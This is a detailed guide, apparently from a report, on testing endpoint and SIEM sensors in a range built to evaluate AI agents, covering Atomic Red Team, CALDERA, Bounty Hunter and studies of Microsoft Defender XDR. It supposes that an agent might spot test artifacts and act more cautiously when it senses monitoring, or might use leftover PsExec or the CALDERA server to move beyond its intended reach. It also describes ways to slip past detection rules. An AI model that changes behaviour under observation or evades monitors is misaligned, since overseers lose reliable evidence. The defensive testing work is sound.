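Changing one word in a test can also affect which rules match. *Suspicious Schtasks Schedule Types*, a high-severity rule by Bencherchali, matches only commands that contain a schedule type such as ONCE or ONLOGON. The library's "spawn" task uses ONCE. If a tester changed that to DAILY, Roth's rule would still match but Bencherchali's wouldn't, so the test would no longer trigger the most serious alert.

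Splunk's *Scheduled Task Deleted Or Created via CMD* rule detects `schtasks.exe` when `cmd.exe` or a Windows script program launched it. An atomic test that uses the command prompt meets this condition, but an AI agent whose own software starts `schtasks.exe` directly might not. The tester should therefore launch the control the same way the agent will launch its commands.

The tool an attacker uses to create a task on another machine affects the network traffic. PowerShell sends the command over HTTP as Windows Remote Management traffic, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Example Mappings*. Other ways use RPC, an older Windows method for calling functions on another machine. A network sensor that decodes one of these protocols may not produce a useful record of the other.

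### Creating the task without event 4698

The tenth test in the file uses a tool called GhostTask to write a scheduled task directly into the Windows Registry, and Windows does not generate event 4698. A range that relies only on event 4698 for evidence of scheduled tasks would have no telemetry for this test.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense identifies two places in the Registry where every implementation of scheduled-task creation leaves an entry. The Center gives its top robustness score to a rule that watches them, although such a rule also fires on a lot of ordinary activity. Running the tenth test would show whether a particular range records changes there, and whether the test's method leaves a file in the Tasks folder, as the more common methods do.

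This test has more requirements than the others because it must run as SYSTEM and relies on two downloaded tools. Windows Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program, may quarantine GhostTask, so the file's suggested workaround is to turn off real-time protection or have Defender ignore the folder. *SoK* (Zilberman, Puzis and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 11 attack-emulation tools, points out that an emulator that needs the antivirus program turned off is unsuitable for evaluating that program. According to the survey, security products would ideally detect the emulated attack but not the emulator's own agent.

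With Defender off, the tenth test can still show whether Sysmon records the Registry change, but not whether an attacker could have brought GhostTask onto the machine unnoticed. Defender must also be turned back on before the AI run, because leaving it off would create the kind of gap the control is meant to find.

### Checking telemetry against written criteria

Searching the logs by hand is manageable for five tests and miserable for two hundred. The security company Secureworks published a program that automates the comparison, and Secureworks' *Atomic Harness* (2023) describes how it works:

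1. The tester lists techniques or individual tests.
2. The harness looks for written criteria that state which events each test should produce.
3. It runs each test and waits some seconds for the sensor to send its telemetry.
4. A separate program, which the tester has to supply, fetches the telemetry and converts it to a simple common format. This is necessary because every endpoint product has a format of its own.
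5. The harness finds the events that belong to the test and compares them with the criteria.

The criteria use categories such as process events, file changes, network flows and Registry events. For a Linux test that creates a hidden file in a hidden directory, the criteria require one process event and two file changes.

A test counts as "Validated" if all the expected events are present and "Partial" if some are missing. The other two results in Secureworks' sample output are "NoTelemetry", given to a test that copies a user's encryption keys, and "Skipped", given to a test that uses a password-stealing tool. Separating skipped tests from those that produced no telemetry avoids the scoring mistake described above, at least for tests that never started.

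For a "Partial" result, Secureworks advises checking the complete telemetry for the period, since the event may be there even though the matching missed it. The harness can also rerun every test that it neither validated nor skipped. A passing retry is good evidence that the sensor can record the action, but a failure soon after the first attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because some EDR products leave out events that they have just reported. If the harness waits a fixed few seconds for telemetry, it will classify slow telemetry as missing.

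The main obstacle is that people have to write the criteria. As of November 2023, criteria existed for 51.5% of the 443 Linux tests, 17.3% of the 202 macOS tests and 12.9% of the 1,167 Windows tests. Windows, which a typical company range mostly runs, therefore had only about 150 tests with criteria, compared with about 230 for Linux. Development seems to have slowed after that. A directory of open-source projects last checked the harness in July 2024 and found that its code had not changed since March. A team with a Windows range will probably have to write most of its own criteria, which is perhaps a few days' work for the 20 or 30 tests that match its attack paths.

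The harness concentrates on telemetry, but Sudhan and Hagen describe a newer approach that also checks alerts. Sudhan, who helps maintain Atomic Red Team, built a server that lets an AI assistant search the library and run tests. In one of their scenarios, the assistant runs a test for a type of hidden network tunnel, queries Splunk through a second connection to check whether the new rule fired, and suggests improvements. They estimate that this takes three to five minutes, compared with more than 30 by hand. Running tests is off by default, and the slides recommend it only in isolated labs. On a range for evaluating AI agents, it would also be wise to keep the server out of their reach, since they could use it to find and run attack commands.

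### A public list of which rule should fire

For the "expected alert" in step 2, a tester with Sigma rules can start from a public list. *Welcome to my sigma redcannary cover project*, by frack113, marks each atomic test with a tick if a Sigma rule exists for it and a cross if none does. Each entry has a page that names the rule. frack113's *Find sigma rule* names Roth's rule for the library's first scheduled-task test, which uses `schtasks`, and the PowerShell rule for the sixth, which uses Windows Management Instrumentation.

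The list covers Windows much more fully than other systems. Among the tests that capture network traffic, four of the five for Windows have a Sigma rule, while none of the 11 for Linux, macOS and FreeBSD do. A cross means only that a test has no Sigma rule, so a Linux range may still record these actions in its telemetry.

A tick, like a coloured square on a heatmap, doesn't show that the rule works on a particular range. The list can also leave out rules. The page for the first scheduled-task test names only Roth's rule, but the test creates a task with the schedule type "onlogon", which Bencherchali's rule also looks for. An alert that isn't on the list may therefore be legitimate, and frack113 warns that a test can generate a lot of noise.

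### Rules that fit the test too closely

The atomic tests are public, and Atomic Red Team's *FAQs* acknowledge that antivirus vendors could, and probably do, use them to build weak detections that make their coverage look better than it is. The *FAQs* give the example of an alert on any file that runs from `C:\AtomicRedTeam`, the library's default folder. A product that relied on such alerts would do very well in the tests but miss an attacker who did the same things from any other folder.

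A rule like this can be written in good faith. frack113's PowerShell rule cites the fourth and sixth scheduled-task tests as its references. One part matches any of six PowerShell commands, including the one that registers a new task, so an attacker who uses PowerShell's task commands in the normal way will have trouble avoiding it. The other part, for Windows Management Instrumentation, requires five strings to appear together, including the option names `-ClassName` and `-NameSpace` as the sixth test writes them. PowerShell also accepts shortened option names, so an attacker could type `-Class` and create the same task without matching the rule. The same person wrote the rule and the list that pairs it with the sixth test, so it would be surprising if that test did not trigger the rule.

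Sigma's labels give some warning of this. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) reports that the Sigma repository now has a tag for the Center's robustness scores. Roth's rule is tagged "stp.1u", where 1 is the lowest, most easily evaded level in the Center's scheme.

The project's main solution is to let testers change a test's inputs, such as a web address or file path, which defeats a rule that matches only the defaults. However, testers can change only the parts that the test's writer made adjustable. In the "spawn" test, these are the program and the time, while the task's name is fixed. The PowerShell test has no inputs. To change the task's name, the tester has to edit the file or type the commands by hand.

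A more thorough check is to run each important test twice, first as published and then with a new task name, a different program and, if possible, the options written differently. If only the published version raises an alert, the rule is matching details specific to that version. The alert still shows that the sensor works, but it is almost no evidence of whether an AI agent's own version would raise one.

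### One test and the rest of the technique

Brandon Denker of the security company Cyborg Security, an enthusiast for the library, writes in *Detection validation* that its tests show "at a basic level" that a control can detect or prevent a technique. He answers "maybe" to whether the control would also catch a PowerShell attack under several layers of disguise. He adds that atomic tests cannot fully replace a red team, meaning people who attack a network as a real intruder would.

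Running every test for a technique adds less coverage than one might expect from the number of tests, because several can use the same implementation. Of the 12 scheduled-task tests, six create their task with `schtasks`, two use PowerShell's task commands, two use Windows Management Instrumentation, one uses an Office macro and one writes to the Registry. A range with only Roth's rule could raise an alert on half of the tests while covering one implementation out of five. Implementation coverage is therefore a better summary than the share of tests that raise an alert. Even running all 12 tests leaves the graphical Task Scheduler untested.

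An alert can also come from the wrong part of a test. The ninth test emulates an attacker modifying an existing task, for which MITRE lists a separate event, 4702. But the script first has to create the task. A rule for new tasks will fire on that step, and a tester might conclude from the alert that the range detects modifications. Creating the task well beforehand and then running only the modification avoids this problem.

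Some things won't fit into a short script, such as the convincing phishing emails and the use of unknown software flaws mentioned in the FAQs. The tests also run separately unless someone arranges them in a sequence, and Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues note that the library has no component for planning an attack. Individual tests therefore can't reveal a sensor that works on the first machine but loses track of an attacker who uses a stolen password to move to a second.

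A single test is still useful, and a failed control supports a stronger conclusion than a successful one. When a plain `schtasks` command leaves no record anywhere, the tester has found a serious gap, and that sensor is unlikely to record more elaborate variants.

### Traces that an agent could find

The tests leave artifacts behind. Those in the scheduled-task file alone can create tasks named "AtomicTask" and "T1053_005_OnLogon", a Registry key named "ATOMIC-T1053.005" and a folder of downloaded tools. Invoke-Atomic also leaves a CSV file listing the tests it ran.

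AI agents usually begin by looking around the machine. If an agent lists the scheduled tasks and finds "AtomicTask", it has a strong hint that somebody is testing the sensors, because the library is public and its test names are probably in the language model's training data. The agent might then behave more cautiously or pay special attention to the techniques named in the file. Leftover tools are a more practical problem. The GhostTask test also downloads PsExec, a Microsoft program for running commands on other machines, which would give an agent that found it a way to move across the network that the range's designer didn't intend.

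Cleanup commands remove only part of what a test leaves behind. For the GhostTask test, they delete the task but not the two downloaded programs. The host's logs also still contain the names of everything that ran.

Restoring the snapshot from step 3 is more reliable, because it returns the whole disk to its earlier state. However, it also undoes any repair made after the snapshot, such as turning on an audit setting that the first round of tests showed was off. The tester should make the repair in the restored machine, run one short control to confirm it, manually delete the task it created, and only then start the agent. A plain name for this last control, such as "Backup check", reveals much less than "AtomicTask".

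The SIEM normally sits on a separate machine, so restoring the workstation does not remove the test records there. The tester needs these records as evidence, but a few hours later the SIEM will also hold the agent's records. The tester can tell the two apart using the CSV file, exported before the restore, and their notes of when each test started and finished.

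## Chained emulation with CALDERA

An attacker who steals a password on one machine and uses it to log in to another leaves records on both, and often on the domain controller. An atomic test reproduces only one part of that activity. Chained emulation runs several techniques in sequence, with each step using what earlier steps obtained.

CALDERA is a widely used free tool for chained emulation. MITRE launched it nearly a decade ago and is now contributing it to the Apache Incubator, the Apache Software Foundation's program for taking on open-source projects (MITRE, 2026).

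### How an operation works

CALDERA consists of a server and small programs called agents, which run on the target machines. Each agent contacts the server, collects a command, runs it and returns the output. According to CALDERA's *Basic Usage*, an agent normally checks in every 60 seconds, but during an attack it pauses for only 2 to 8 seconds between steps.

The commands come from abilities. An ability is a scripted action with an ATT&CK label, much like an atomic test, but it can also have a parser that extracts information from the output. CALDERA stores each piece, such as a file path or a password, as a fact. The server fills placeholders in later commands with these facts. If a search finds three files, the server can generate a copy command for each.

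An adversary profile is an ordered list of abilities. The "Thief" profile, for example, creates a folder, finds sensitive files, copies them into the folder, compresses it and uploads the archive. To start an operation, the tester chooses a profile, a group of agents and a planner, the module that decides what to run next. The default "atomic" planner, which is unrelated to Atomic Red Team, sends each agent one command at a time in the profile's order. The batch planner sends every command whose required facts are available, waits for the results, and then checks which commands the new facts allow. The atomic planner suits sensor tests better because overlapping actions are harder to tell apart in the logs.

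An operation's visibility limit can quietly exclude the actions that a tester most wants to run. Every ability has a visibility score, 50 by default, and an operation skips any ability that scores above its limit, 51 by default. In an example from the documentation, an ability that captures network traffic gains 3 points if CALDERA has found certain antivirus products on the host, so a default operation would skip it. This suits imitating a careful attacker, but a tester who is checking sensors should raise the limit.

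When the operation ends, CALDERA runs the abilities' cleanup commands in reverse order and deletes the files it downloaded for them, but the agents keep running. An agent removed from the server's list also keeps running and reappears at its next check-in. Before an AI run, the tester has to kill every CALDERA agent or restore the machines' snapshots.

### Importing the atomic tests

The Atomic plugin imports all of Atomic Red Team's tests, according to CALDERA's *Plugin library*. Each test becomes an ability, so a tester can build a profile from tests that have already worked individually, and CALDERA logs when each one ran.

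According to a copy of the plugin's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the plugin converts most references to the library's files when importing tests but leaves some unchanged, so a few tests may fail for that reason alone. The library labels its tests by technique and not by tactic, so when a technique serves several tactics, the plugin may assign the wrong one. A scheduled task, for instance, can serve execution, persistence or privilege escalation. A wrong assignment doesn't affect the telemetry, but it would put the result in the wrong column of a heatmap.

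The more serious limitation is that the library's test format has no place for a parser, so imported tests will usually run one after another without passing data to each other. They share a convenient log, but they remain isolated tests unless the tester adds parsers and placeholders to connect them.

### What a chain can test

Some detection rules need more than one event, such as a rule that raises an alert when ten failed logins are followed by a successful one from the same address. A test that produces only failed logins or only a successful one can't trigger it. The rule also needs both kinds of record to reach the SIEM within its time window and to name the account and address in the same way. Single tests can confirm that each log arrives, but checking whether the rule can connect them requires running the full sequence.

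Movement between machines raises similar problems. For *LMDG*, Mabrouk, Hatem and colleagues (2025) built a network of 25 virtual machines and used CALDERA to run 35 multi-stage attacks on it amid simulated office work. In one scenario, the attacker logs in to a server with a stolen password, moves from there to a domain controller, steals the credentials of an administrator who recently used it, and reads a restricted folder on a file server. This leaves evidence on three machines. An isolated test of the credential theft would produce only the middle part of that evidence, and a freshly restored machine might hold no administrator credentials to steal.

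The scenario also exercises the identity logs, which record which account logged in where. An atomic test run under a local account on one workstation may never involve the domain controller, so it can't reveal that the domain controller's logs aren't being forwarded. The scenario also exercises sensors between two parts of a network, which record nothing until traffic crosses from one part to the other.

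However, chains are more fragile than single tests. If one step fails, the steps that depend on it never run, and the tester can't learn whether the sensors would have recorded them. Four of the seven scenarios that Mabrouk and colleagues designed did not succeed, possibly because of protections in recent versions of Windows.

### Matching the operation log to alerts

CALDERA records each command, the process that ran it, its result and several times. Caldera's *Operation Results* includes a sample report from a run of the "Thief" profile on a Mac. Three of its steps show how to use the times:

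| Step | Server made the command available | Agent ran it | Server received the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find files of a certain type | 22:07:22 | 22:08:02 | 22:08:56 | Found one |
| Copy that file to the collection folder | 22:10:47 | 22:10:55 | 22:10:55 | Failed |
| Upload the compressed folder | 22:13:07 | 22:14:02 | 22:14:02 | Succeeded |

The tester should search the sensors' records around the time in the third column, which is the report's `agent_reported_time` field. The `run` field holds the time when the server received the result. For the file search, a tester who used `run` would look 54 seconds too late.

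The copy command could not find the file, apparently because it wrote the space in a folder's name incorrectly. The copying program still started, so there should be a record of a new process but not of a new file. The operation continued, and two other copy commands succeeded, so the later upload had files to send.

Google Cloud's *Timestamp definitions*, which describes the company's SIEM, distinguishes the time of an event from the times when the SIEM received it and when it created the detection. If a rule runs every five minutes, an alert about the upload might appear at 22:18 and still refer to an event at 22:14:02. The event time is the one to match. When a rule combines several events, its detection timestamp is the end of the detection window. An alert that connects the file search with the upload could therefore carry the time 22:14:02, and a tester who checked only that time would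 count only the upload as detected.

CALDERA stores times in UTC, but its web interface displays them in local time. This difference led one user to complain on GitHub that the exported times were two hours off.

On a busy machine, even an accurate timestamp is weak evidence that the attack caused an event, because ordinary activity continues during the attack. Mabrouk and colleagues instead use Windows process-creation records to find every process the CALDERA agent started, directly or indirectly, during each step. They then label the log entries and network connections with those process IDs. They also extend each step's time window past the finish time in CALDERA's log, because some activity begins late.

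This is much more precise than matching by time, but it would miss actions that another process carries out on the attacker's behalf. For example, the Windows Task Scheduler starts scheduled programs itself, and a domain controller's login records don't contain the process ID from the attacking workstation. The tester has to match such records by account, machine and time.

CALDERA can export the log as a full report or as a shorter event log, which is easier to import into a SIEM but leaves out skipped steps. Cleanup commands also appear in the log under the name and technique of the action they undo. In the sample, "Compress staged directory" appears twice, and the second entry is the command that deletes the archive. Counting that entry as a second test of the technique would lead to a false report of a missed detection.

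### Bounty Hunter and varied attack paths

CALDERA's default planner takes the same route every time. Bounty Hunter, a plugin by Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues, lets CALDERA choose its own route to a goal and vary it between runs.

The Bounty Hunter paper compares 13 existing tools and research systems on four requirements: pursuing a goal without human help, covering a wide range of techniques, adjusting the attacker's behaviour, and varying the attack path. None met all four. CALDERA, for instance, can plan an attack but concentrates on the steps after a break-in. The paper still judges it the most suitable platform for practical use. Bounty Hunter meets all four requirements in the paper's assessment, as expected, since the same researchers chose the requirements and built the tool to meet them. The requirements don't cover how accurately a tool logs its actions, which matters more for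 checking sensors.

Bounty Hunter knows which facts each action needs and which it produces. It gives the goal a large reward, 1,000 by default, and works backwards:

value of an action = its own reward + 0.4 × the value of the best action that can follow it

If the goal is to upload a folder, worth 1,000, and every other action has a reward of 1, compressing the folder is worth 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401. Finding the folder is worth 1 + 0.4 × 401, or about 161. The planner runs the most valuable action for which it has the facts. When an action fails, the planner tries another way to obtain the missing fact.

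In the main experiment, Bounty Hunter started with only a range of network addresses and took control of a small Windows domain in about 12.5 minutes. It searched local scripts for a password, found none, and obtained one by another method. The failed search is still useful for a sensor test because it ran, so the sensors should have recorded it.

The planner can vary the path by choosing actions at random, with more valuable ones more likely. Over 1,000 runs with the default reward, it produced 999 different sequences, averaging about 16 actions. Raising the goal's reward to 10,000 made the attacks more direct, with 628 different sequences averaging about five actions. This variety can expose a rule that works only when events arrive in one order. The runs mostly rearranged the same actions or added unrelated ones, though, so they didn't test 999 different implementations. A tester can fix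 the random seed to repeat a sequence after changing a sensor.

Bounty Hunter can also favor noisy or quiet actions. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues scored two ways of collecting information about the domain by running them in a test environment. Each high-severity Sigma alert added 3 points, each medium one 2 and each low one 1, while Sysmon records added 1 point per 100. The "stealthy" version still scored 7.25, from one high alert, two medium alerts and 25 records, so it was quiet only relative to the other version. The scores also depend on working sensors. If Sysmon had stopped in the test environment, every action would look stealthy, and the planner would be using scores that reflected the fault rather than the attack.

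### SIMPLE-ICS, an industrial range

*Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (Pramadi, Spyridopoulos and Kumar, 2026) describes a larger deployment. The range, SIMPLE-ICS, has 51 virtual machines and imitates a company with an office network and two simulated factory processes. A network sensor monitors each of its five internal segments, and the office workstations run an open-source endpoint monitor.

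The attack follows real campaigns against Ukraine's power grid. It starts with a phishing email in the office, passes through the machine that engineers use to reach the factory network, and ends with changes to the industrial process. Before running it, Pramadi and colleagues wrote down the telemetry that each phase should produce. The following is a selection:

| Phase | How they ran it | Telemetry they expected |
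|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | By hand | Network malware alerts, new processes, firewall logs |
| Credential theft | CALDERA | Windows login events, access to the memory that holds passwords |
| Movement towards the factory | CALDERA, with stolen credentials | Login records, file-sharing and remote-desktop connections |
| Changes to the process | CALDERA's plugin for Modbus, an industrial protocol | Controller change logs, process commands, alarms |

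The last row shows why detecting every step of a chain requires different kinds of sensors. An office workstation's log can't record a change inside a factory controller, but a network sensor that parses Modbus may record the command that caused it.

The range also has simulated staff, including engineers who log in to the connecting machine twice a day for maintenance. Their logins are a good negative control, because a rule that alerted on every login to that machine would detect the attack but also flag the engineers.

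However, the published evaluation mostly reports network speed, packet loss and computing load, not which of the expected records appeared for each technique. It includes a screenshot of alerts captioned as detected attacks. The legible alert is from the network monitor Suricata, and its name begins "ET USER_AGENTS Go HT". A user agent is the text a program uses to identify itself to a web server. Caldera's default agent is written in the programming language Go and contacts its server over HTTP, so its routine check-ins probably triggered the alert, which would then have appeared even without an attack.

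### Alerts about the tool instead of the technique

The main weakness of chained emulation as evidence of coverage is that CALDERA's own program can trigger alerts. An alert that appears while CALDERA creates a scheduled task may be a response to the program rather than the task. Counting that alert as a detection of scheduled tasks would then overstate what the range can detect. An AI agent working through an ordinary remote login would not run CALDERA's program, so it might create the same task without triggering the alert.

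In *Laccolith*, Orbinato, Feliciano and colleagues (2023) compared emulation tools against five popular antivirus products and found that CALDERA could not avoid detection. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues likewise report that common antivirus software blocks the default agents, so testers have to turn it off or add an exception. But if the exception also covers the processes that the agent starts, the product may ignore a technique that it would otherwise have detected.

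To help separate alerts caused by the CALDERA agent from those caused by the techniques, the tester installs the agent, leaves it idle for about an hour, and lists the alerts that appear. If the same alerts recur during the operation, they are not evidence that the sensors detected a technique. For the remaining alerts, the tester checks the process, file or connection listed in each one. If the cause is still unclear, repeating the step without CALDERA, for instance with Invoke-Atomic, usually identifies it.

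By default, each new agent runs an ability called "Avoid logs", which clears the machine's command history, even if the agent is otherwise idle. In Caldera's sample report, this happened at 18:42, more than three hours before the operation began, and it appears under the agent's details instead of among the operation's steps. Clearing the history could set off an alert that seems to have no cause, or erase a record that the tester wanted. The tester can remove the ability from the server's settings before installing any agents.

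The agent's default file name, "splunkd", also causes confusion because Splunk's own background program has the same name. On a range that uses Splunk, giving the agent's file a different name makes the logs much easier to read.

### Initial access, and when to use single tests

Most of CALDERA's abilities emulate what an attacker does after breaking in. The Access plugin adds some ways of breaking in, but Pramadi and colleagues still sent their phishing email by hand. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues had to build a separate component for the first break-in, and they replaced the phishing in the campaign they were imitating with password guessing. A chain that starts with a CALDERA agent installed can't test the email gateway or the logs of an internet-facing server. If an AI agent will have to break in from outside, the tester needs separate controls for that stage.

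The CALDERA server can run commands on every machine that still has a CALDERA agent. MITRE's *Caldera* warns that the server has only basic security features and should stay on a protected network. Its standard installation instructions include a public default username and password. The tester should therefore shut the server down or disconnect it before an AI run.

Single tests are better for finding out why an alert is missing, because a tester can change an audit setting and rerun the test with no other attack activity in the logs. Single tests are also better for comparing several implementations of one technique, and for machines where antivirus software has to stay on and would block CALDERA's agent. A chain is worth the extra work once the single tests along the same route have passed, because a missing alert is then more likely to come from the connection between steps than from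 a sensor that never worked.

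## A commercial endpoint product under repeated automated attack

The tests so far rely on a sensor staying the same unless someone on the range changes it, which is not a safe assumption for a commercial EDR product. The vendor can update the product at any time and usually keeps its rules secret. The product may also respond to an attack automatically, which changes what the attacker can do next.

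*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) records in unusual detail what happened when an automated attacker repeatedly attacked a network protected by a commercial endpoint detection and response (EDR) product. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the attacker, NodeZero. They built a framework for evaluating AI agents that choose an EDR product's settings, and tried it on two language models. They present the lessons about measuring such a product as their main contribution, rather than the comparison of the models. Several of those lessons rely on NodeZero's own record of its actions.

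### The lab and the attacker

The lab is an extended version of Game of Active Directory, a deliberately vulnerable practice network. Its eight hosts, which run in Microsoft's cloud, are three domain controllers, three servers, a workstation and a Linux machine. The hosts are split between two separately administered groups of domains, so NodeZero has to steal credentials in one group and use them to enter the other.

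The EDR product was Microsoft Defender XDR. Two of its parts matter here:

- **Attack surface reduction rules** each block or log one kind of risky behaviour, such as reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. The customer chooses which rules to turn on. In this experiment, a language model chose.
- **Automated investigation and response** acts without being asked. It can isolate a machine or "contain" an account, which means blocking the account's file-sharing, remote-call and remote-desktop connections. Prinos and Brush left it at the default setting, full automation.

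The tests ran with Defender's cloud-delivered protection turned off because Microsoft changes the intelligence behind it on its own schedule. The tested product therefore differed slightly from the one most companies run.

Over nine days, NodeZero ran 20 penetration tests, each lasting one to two hours. Four were baselines with all the rules off, and the other 16 each ran after one of the two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, chose the settings. NodeZero logged 2,388 events. Defender produced about 207,000 records, which the paper calls alerts.

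### What the preflight checks test

Before each experiment, the software checks that it can reach every host and that Defender's agent is enrolled and healthy. It also checks two cloud logins, disk space, the connection to the database of attack results, and the queue of waiting penetration tests. An unreachable host stops the experiment, while leftover alerts or a raised risk score produce only a warning.

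The checks are sensible, since an experiment can take four hours. But none of them performs a known attack action, so they can't show whether a rule fires. A healthy agent can still have a needed rule switched off, or send its records much later than the tester expects. Running a positive control for each rule, from a known process at a known time, would have answered several questions that the results leave open.

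### Joining the attacker's log to Defender's records

After each run, the software collects NodeZero's log, Defender's records and some Windows event logs. It takes the event logs directly from the hosts because some local events do not reliably reach Defender's search interface.

The software labels each NodeZero step with an ATT&CK technique. It then looks for Defender records from the same host within a time window, which it widens to allow for late records and differences between clocks. It also flags any step that succeeded even though an active rule should have stopped it.

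Matching by host and time is especially weak here, because Defender produced an average of about 10,000 records per run. In the paper's summary table, 86% to 100% of joined events have some detection. This can't be the share of NodeZero's actions that Defender detected, because one run has 4,260 joined events, more than NodeZero logged in all 20 runs combined.

The results for individual rules are more informative because they compare one kind of attack action with the rule meant to stop it and identify the process that triggered the rule.

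### Two rules that fired at the wrong times

One of the two rules targets credential theft from LSASS. The other targets commands that an attacker starts through PsExec or Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI).

| | Credential-theft rule | PsExec and WMI rule |
|---|---|---|
| NodeZero actions of that kind | 370 | 66 |
| Times the rule fired | 55 | 47 |
| Firings divided by actions | 15% | 71% |
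| Blocks logged within 60 seconds of a matching action | 0 | 0 |

A rule can fire on activity unrelated to the attack, so the percentages can't be read as detection rates. The program `svchost.exe`, which runs Windows services, caused 38 of the credential-theft rule's 55 firings, or 69%. Microsoft's cloud management agents caused four. The other 13 came from system programs, including the command prompt and PowerShell, which attackers also use. Later in the paper, Prinos and Brush give a different breakdown, with 89% from `svchost.exe`, 11% from the cloud agents and none from the attacker. The two breakdowns can't both be right, but in both the rule fired mostly on ordinary activity.

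An evaluator might mistake 55 blocked credential thefts during an AI run for evidence that the product had repeatedly caught the agent. Leaving the lab idle for a few hours with the rule on would probably have exposed the mistake, but the paper reports no such negative control.

The number of actions is also doubtful. According to the paper, the models deployed both rules in every experiment, but its list of their choices shows one experiment with neither rule and another without the PsExec and WMI rule. If the 370 and 66 actions include those runs, the percentages understate how often the rules fired while they were on. The count of firings is doubtful too, because a separate table attributes only 51 blocks to these rules, exactly half of the 102 firings. Some firings may only have logged the action, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

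The timing is the most useful result for planning a sensor test. The median gap between an action and the rule's record was 8 to 24 minutes. Prinos and Brush attribute this to throttling, which Microsoft documents. For these rules, Defender's search table shows one event per process per hour, with the time of the first occurrence. If the same process sets off a rule at 14:03, 14:20 and 14:41, the table shows only 14:03, and a search around 14:41 finds nothing.

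Throttling means that the 47 firings could represent more than 47 blocks, but it doesn't fully explain the zeros in the table. The first block in each hour keeps its own timestamp, so if a rule had stopped the attacker, some of those first blocks should have fallen within a minute of the action. The credential-theft rule was probably reacting mostly to something else. The other rule's delays are harder to explain, because it often fired on processes that NodeZero had started. Perhaps NodeZero logged the start of a step and ran the command some minutes later.

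A tester can avoid much of this confusion by waiting more than an hour before repeating a control. If a control seems to have left no record, the tester should search the whole preceding hour and check which process each record names.

### Interventions that left no record

NodeZero's log also provides a check on Defender that doesn't depend on Defender's own records. In 15 cases, a target machine fetched NodeZero's program but something stopped it from running. Defender recorded a block on the same host within five minutes in 13 of these cases, but not in the other two.

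Prinos and Brush conclude that 13% of interventions were missing from the telemetry. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 2% to 40%, even if the cases were independent. The two programs may also have failed for reasons unrelated to Defender, or Defender may have recorded the blocks under a type that Prinos and Brush did not count.

On the other hand, a few of the 13 matches may be coincidences, because a window of five minutes before or after is generous and some runs had hundreds of blocks.

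Whatever the exact share, evaluators should keep the full output of every command an AI agent runs. The only sign that the product intervened may be a program that stops as soon as it starts, or a Windows access error on something that worked in an earlier control run.

### Containment changed while the settings stayed the same

Defender's automated response varied far more than the rules did. In the baseline run on 18 May 2026, Defender recorded 111 containment events, each one a blocked connection or session. In the baseline run on 20 May, with the same lab and settings, it recorded 991, including the first records of blocked remote calls and remote-desktop sessions.

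The experiments came in four pairs. In each pair, both models started from the same baseline run.

| Pair | Containment events in the baseline | In the last run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | In the last run with Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 991 | 305 | 303 |
| 2 | 111 | 387 | 86 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 71 | 34 | 924 |

The two baselines are poor evidence for Prinos and Brush's conclusion that the automated response itself changed during the experiment, though it may have. The team began a full cleanup of old alerts only after the second pair, so earlier attacks could have affected either baseline. NodeZero also takes a somewhat different route each time. The order of the baselines is unclear too, because the table lists 991 in the first pair and 111 in the second, while the text dates the 111 two days earlier. Unless the pairs ran out of order, either the table or the text is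 wrong, and the number may have fallen rather than risen.

The fourth pair is better evidence that the product was unstable. By then the team was clearing old alerts between runs. Foundation-Sec-8B's only choice was to disable a protection that was already off, so the configuration was effectively the baseline, yet containment events rose from 71 to 924. Nobody knows why, but a single baseline run would have been a badly misleading guide to the next run.

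Containment also depended on the account. Defender almost always contained "robb.stark", which NodeZero used for its first foothold, but not the administrator accounts and other domain users that NodeZero took over later. A control run from an administrator account chosen for convenience might therefore never trigger the response that an AI agent would face.

The rules the models chose accounted for only about 1% of the blocks in the 16 later runs, and automated containment accounted for the rest. Comparing the total number of blocks before and after turning on a rule would therefore mostly measure automated containment.

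### When the tests change the sensor

In early trials, alerts from one penetration test were still open when the next began. As the alerts accumulated, Defender rated the hosts as high risk and its automated response became more aggressive. It contained accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's credential theft and movement between hosts before they could produce telemetry, so several runs in a row yielded almost no data.

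In those runs, Defender was reacting to alerts from earlier tests. Anyone who saw only those runs might have wrongly concluded that NodeZero was a weak attacker or that the sensors weren't recording.

Running controls before an AI run can cause the same problem. The controls are supposed to raise alerts, and if those alerts stay open, the agent will face a product that is already treating the network as compromised. The agent may then fail at a step that would have worked on a fresh network. Restoring the machines' snapshots won't fix this, because Defender keeps its alerts and incidents in Microsoft's cloud.

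After each experiment, the cleanup software removes the rules from the hosts, closes alerts and incidents, releases isolated machines and resets the risk scores. It can't release contained accounts, so a person has to do that in Defender's web portal. A range team should do all of this between the last control and the AI run, then check that the account the agent will use can still connect to the other machines.

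Defender also has a setting that turns automated response off. Using it would make runs easier to compare, but the range would no longer represent a company that uses the default. Prinos and Brush suggest reporting the effects of the rules and the automation side by side, using separate experiments to isolate each. For sensor tests, a reasonable compromise is to run the controls with automation off to see what the product records, then repeat a few with it on.

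These results all come from one product, one attacker and one small lab. Prinos and Brush leave open whether other EDR products or attackers built on language models would produce similar results.

### Delays and retests in an earlier study

*An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Karantzas and Patsakis, 2021) is an older study that covers many more products in less depth. It began as a test of eleven EDR products, and the version revised in January 2022 lists 28 products, including five endpoint protection packages without full EDR functions. Each product faced four attacks, each starting with a different malicious file: a Control Panel file, a web application file, an ordinary program, and a library that Microsoft Teams would load.

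More than half of the 112 attacks succeeded, and most of the successful ones raised no alert. In most cases the product was running with strict settings, often with every protection it offered.

These figures are weak evidence of how the same products perform in 2026, since vendors have had five years to change the products. The attacks were also designed to attract as little attention as possible, so they were not positive controls. A product that missed them might still have detected a plain version of the same technique.

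The individual results are still useful because they show similar problems in other products. In one test of an F-Secure product, the alert arrived five hours after the attack, and in a second test it took 25 minutes. A tester who checked after an hour would have recorded a miss in the first test and a detection in the second. Sophos's product apparently stopped the malicious library from loading but raised no alert, so a tester who counted only alerts would have missed the block.

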